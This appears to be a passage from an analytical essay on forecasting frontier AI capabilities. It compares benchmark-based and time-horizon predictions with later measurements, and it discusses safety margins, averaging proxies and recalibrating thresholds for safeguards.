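Ruan and colleagues successfully predicted GPT-4's performance on two benchmarks for AI agents, but the test was small. They set aside the top tenth of models on each benchmark, which left only three scores to predict: GPT-4's on both and Claude 2's on one. In a stricter test, they published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The curves remained accurate on tasks where earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability, such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. But each prediction started from the new model's own scores on simple tests, so the method could not predict when a model with those scores would appear.

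Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used models' release dates to predict benchmark scores. They first extended a straight-line trend in general capability over release dates, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted capability into a benchmark score. They tried two measures of capability: the first principal component of several benchmarks, and Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

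When the method was tested by hiding later models and predicting their scores from earlier ones, the typical error was 8.2 percentage points with the principal component and 9.5 with Elo, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. Some of these predictions were for only two months ahead, so the tests are weak evidence about forecasts of a year or more.

Pimpale and colleagues then used Elo to forecast performance on three benchmarks for AI agents. The target is 90% on two of them. The third, RE-Bench, tests AI research engineering, and its target is a score of 1, the level of human experts.

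| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple harness | Same, best public harnesses | Target reached | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The target dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best public harnesses. With the simple harness, the SWE-bench date moves from March 2026 to January 2028. Elicitation alone changed the forecast by 22 months, much more than the 8 hidden points did in the invented example.

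When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best published score was 80.9%, about 6 points below what Pimpale and colleagues had forecast for January. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they did not account for models that reason at length. The SWE-bench forecast was too high, possibly because of flaws in the test. Their curve levelled off at 100%, but OpenAI's audit implies that a model relying on skill alone could hardly score above 84%, so a forecaster could have been right about programming skill and still have overestimated the score.

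The link between the ECI and time horizons has had the most use. Ho and colleagues fitted it on their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Capability had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that line to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, or 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

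Ho and colleagues also checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024, which they chose as the hardest case. It would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because reasoning models were about to speed it up.

Later forecasts based on the link have missed by similar amounts in both directions. Aigazine, a secondary source, reports that Epoch AI used the index in December 2025 to estimate horizons of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2. METR's estimates were about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 and, according to Lee, about six hours for GPT-5.2. The index-based estimates were too low by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, or three to four months of progress. Part of the error for Opus 4.5 may come from Anthropic's focus on coding, which counts for more in METR's tasks than in the general index.

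For Claude Mythos Preview, the forecast was instead too high. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by the statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting, found that Anthropic's version of the index explained more than 99% of the variance in the logarithm of past 50% horizons. It also found a clear relationship between the index and 80% horizons. The consultant predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

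The comparison was imperfect because METR had tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's index value was for the launched version. In a follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant lowered the estimate to 4.6 hours after Anthropic recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. The choice of tests changed the prediction by 16%, even though the model was the same.

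Misses of three or four months are good for technology forecasting, and close to the error that a correlation of 0.9 implied in the invented example. But these forecasts all predict one benchmark from others. The gap between a benchmark and real work can be far larger. At five index points per doubling, the 33-fold gap that Naam estimated for OpenAI equals about 25 points, which is more than the distance to the threshold in the example.

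### Safety margins

A developer can allow for error by acting before the index reaches the estimated threshold. In the invented example, a developer that accepts a 5% chance of acting too late because of ordinary scatter needs a margin of 1.64 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, that margin is about 9.6 points, so the developer acts at an index of 180 instead of 190, after 0.9 years instead of 1.5.

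The drawback is that safeguards usually arrive before anyone needs them, almost eight months early on average. During that time, legitimate users lose access to useful functions, and the developer may lose customers to competitors that chose a smaller margin. With a correlation of 0.73, the margin grows to 18 points and the developer would have to act in less than four months. A margin that large covers nearly every new model, so the index no longer helps decide which models need safeguards.

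A margin in index points also covers less time if progress speeds up. The 9.6 points equal almost eight months of progress at 15 points a year, but under four months at 30. Developers that need a fixed time to prepare safeguards should therefore set the margin in months and recalculate the points whenever the growth rate changes.

### Several unlike proxies

Averaging several proxies reduces the error only if they go wrong for different reasons. For k proxies with the same leftover error, whose errors correlate with one another at c,

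error of the average = error of one × √[(1 + (k − 1) × c) / k]

Averaging four proxies with unrelated errors would cut the error from 5.8 points (more than four months) to 2.9 (just over two). If their errors correlate at 0.7, the average is still off by 5.1 points. Four multiple-choice biology tests would probably have correlated errors like these, since none of them covers laboratory work.

It is hard to tell in advance which proxies will work. SWE-bench Verified tests software skills, as most of METR's tasks do, but Ho and colleagues found that it predicted time horizons less accurately than guessing the average.

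Forecasters who worry most about being late might use the earliest date that any proxy gives. With four equally good proxies whose errors are unrelated, that date would be almost five months too early on average, and adding more proxies would make it earlier still.

Using dissimilar proxies also costs more, because someone has to invent and run them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

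At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. That is close to the 20-hour time horizon that abstatisticalconsulting predicted for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models that made real progress. The match may be a coincidence because the two measures define success very differently, but agreement between such different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two question sets. The contest covers only one narrow kind of AI research.

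### Regular recalibration

Forecasters can also keep re-estimating the numbers in the formula. The growth rate is the easiest to check, because doing so requires only new benchmark scores. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one, so they recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation.

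Checking b is much harder because it requires measurements of real skill, such as uplift trials. Suppose researchers run a trial every six months, and each one locates skill on the index scale with the same 5.8-point error. After two years they would have five results covering 30 index points, and their estimate of b, relative to its old value, would have a standard error of about 0.24. They could barely distinguish a fall to 0.7 from no change. By then, models in the example would have crossed the threshold six months earlier if b had not changed, but would still be about two months away from it if b had fallen to 0.7. Larger trials would help only if the error comes from having too few participants. If it comes from real differences between models, researchers would have to test more models in each round.

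Trials are also slow. The laboratory trial with novices took more than a year, during which an index growing at 15 points a year would cover about two thirds of the distance to the threshold. By the time the results came out, developers would have replaced the models tested. Researchers could still use the results to correct the height of the line, which takes less data than correcting its slope. A single good trial could show, for example, that every forecast based on the old line was a year too early.

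Recalibration can also introduce errors. For example, the measured growth rate changed when METR adopted a new task set in January 2026. A month later, METR already needed to design longer tasks. Re-running old models on each new set would distinguish a change in the tasks from a change in the trend, but it would make every update more expensive, and some developers withdraw old models. A developer that recalibrates its own thresholds also has an incentive to accept corrections that delay crossing them and question corrections that bring the crossing forward. It could reduce that temptation by publishing, before each trial, how far each possible result would move the threshold.
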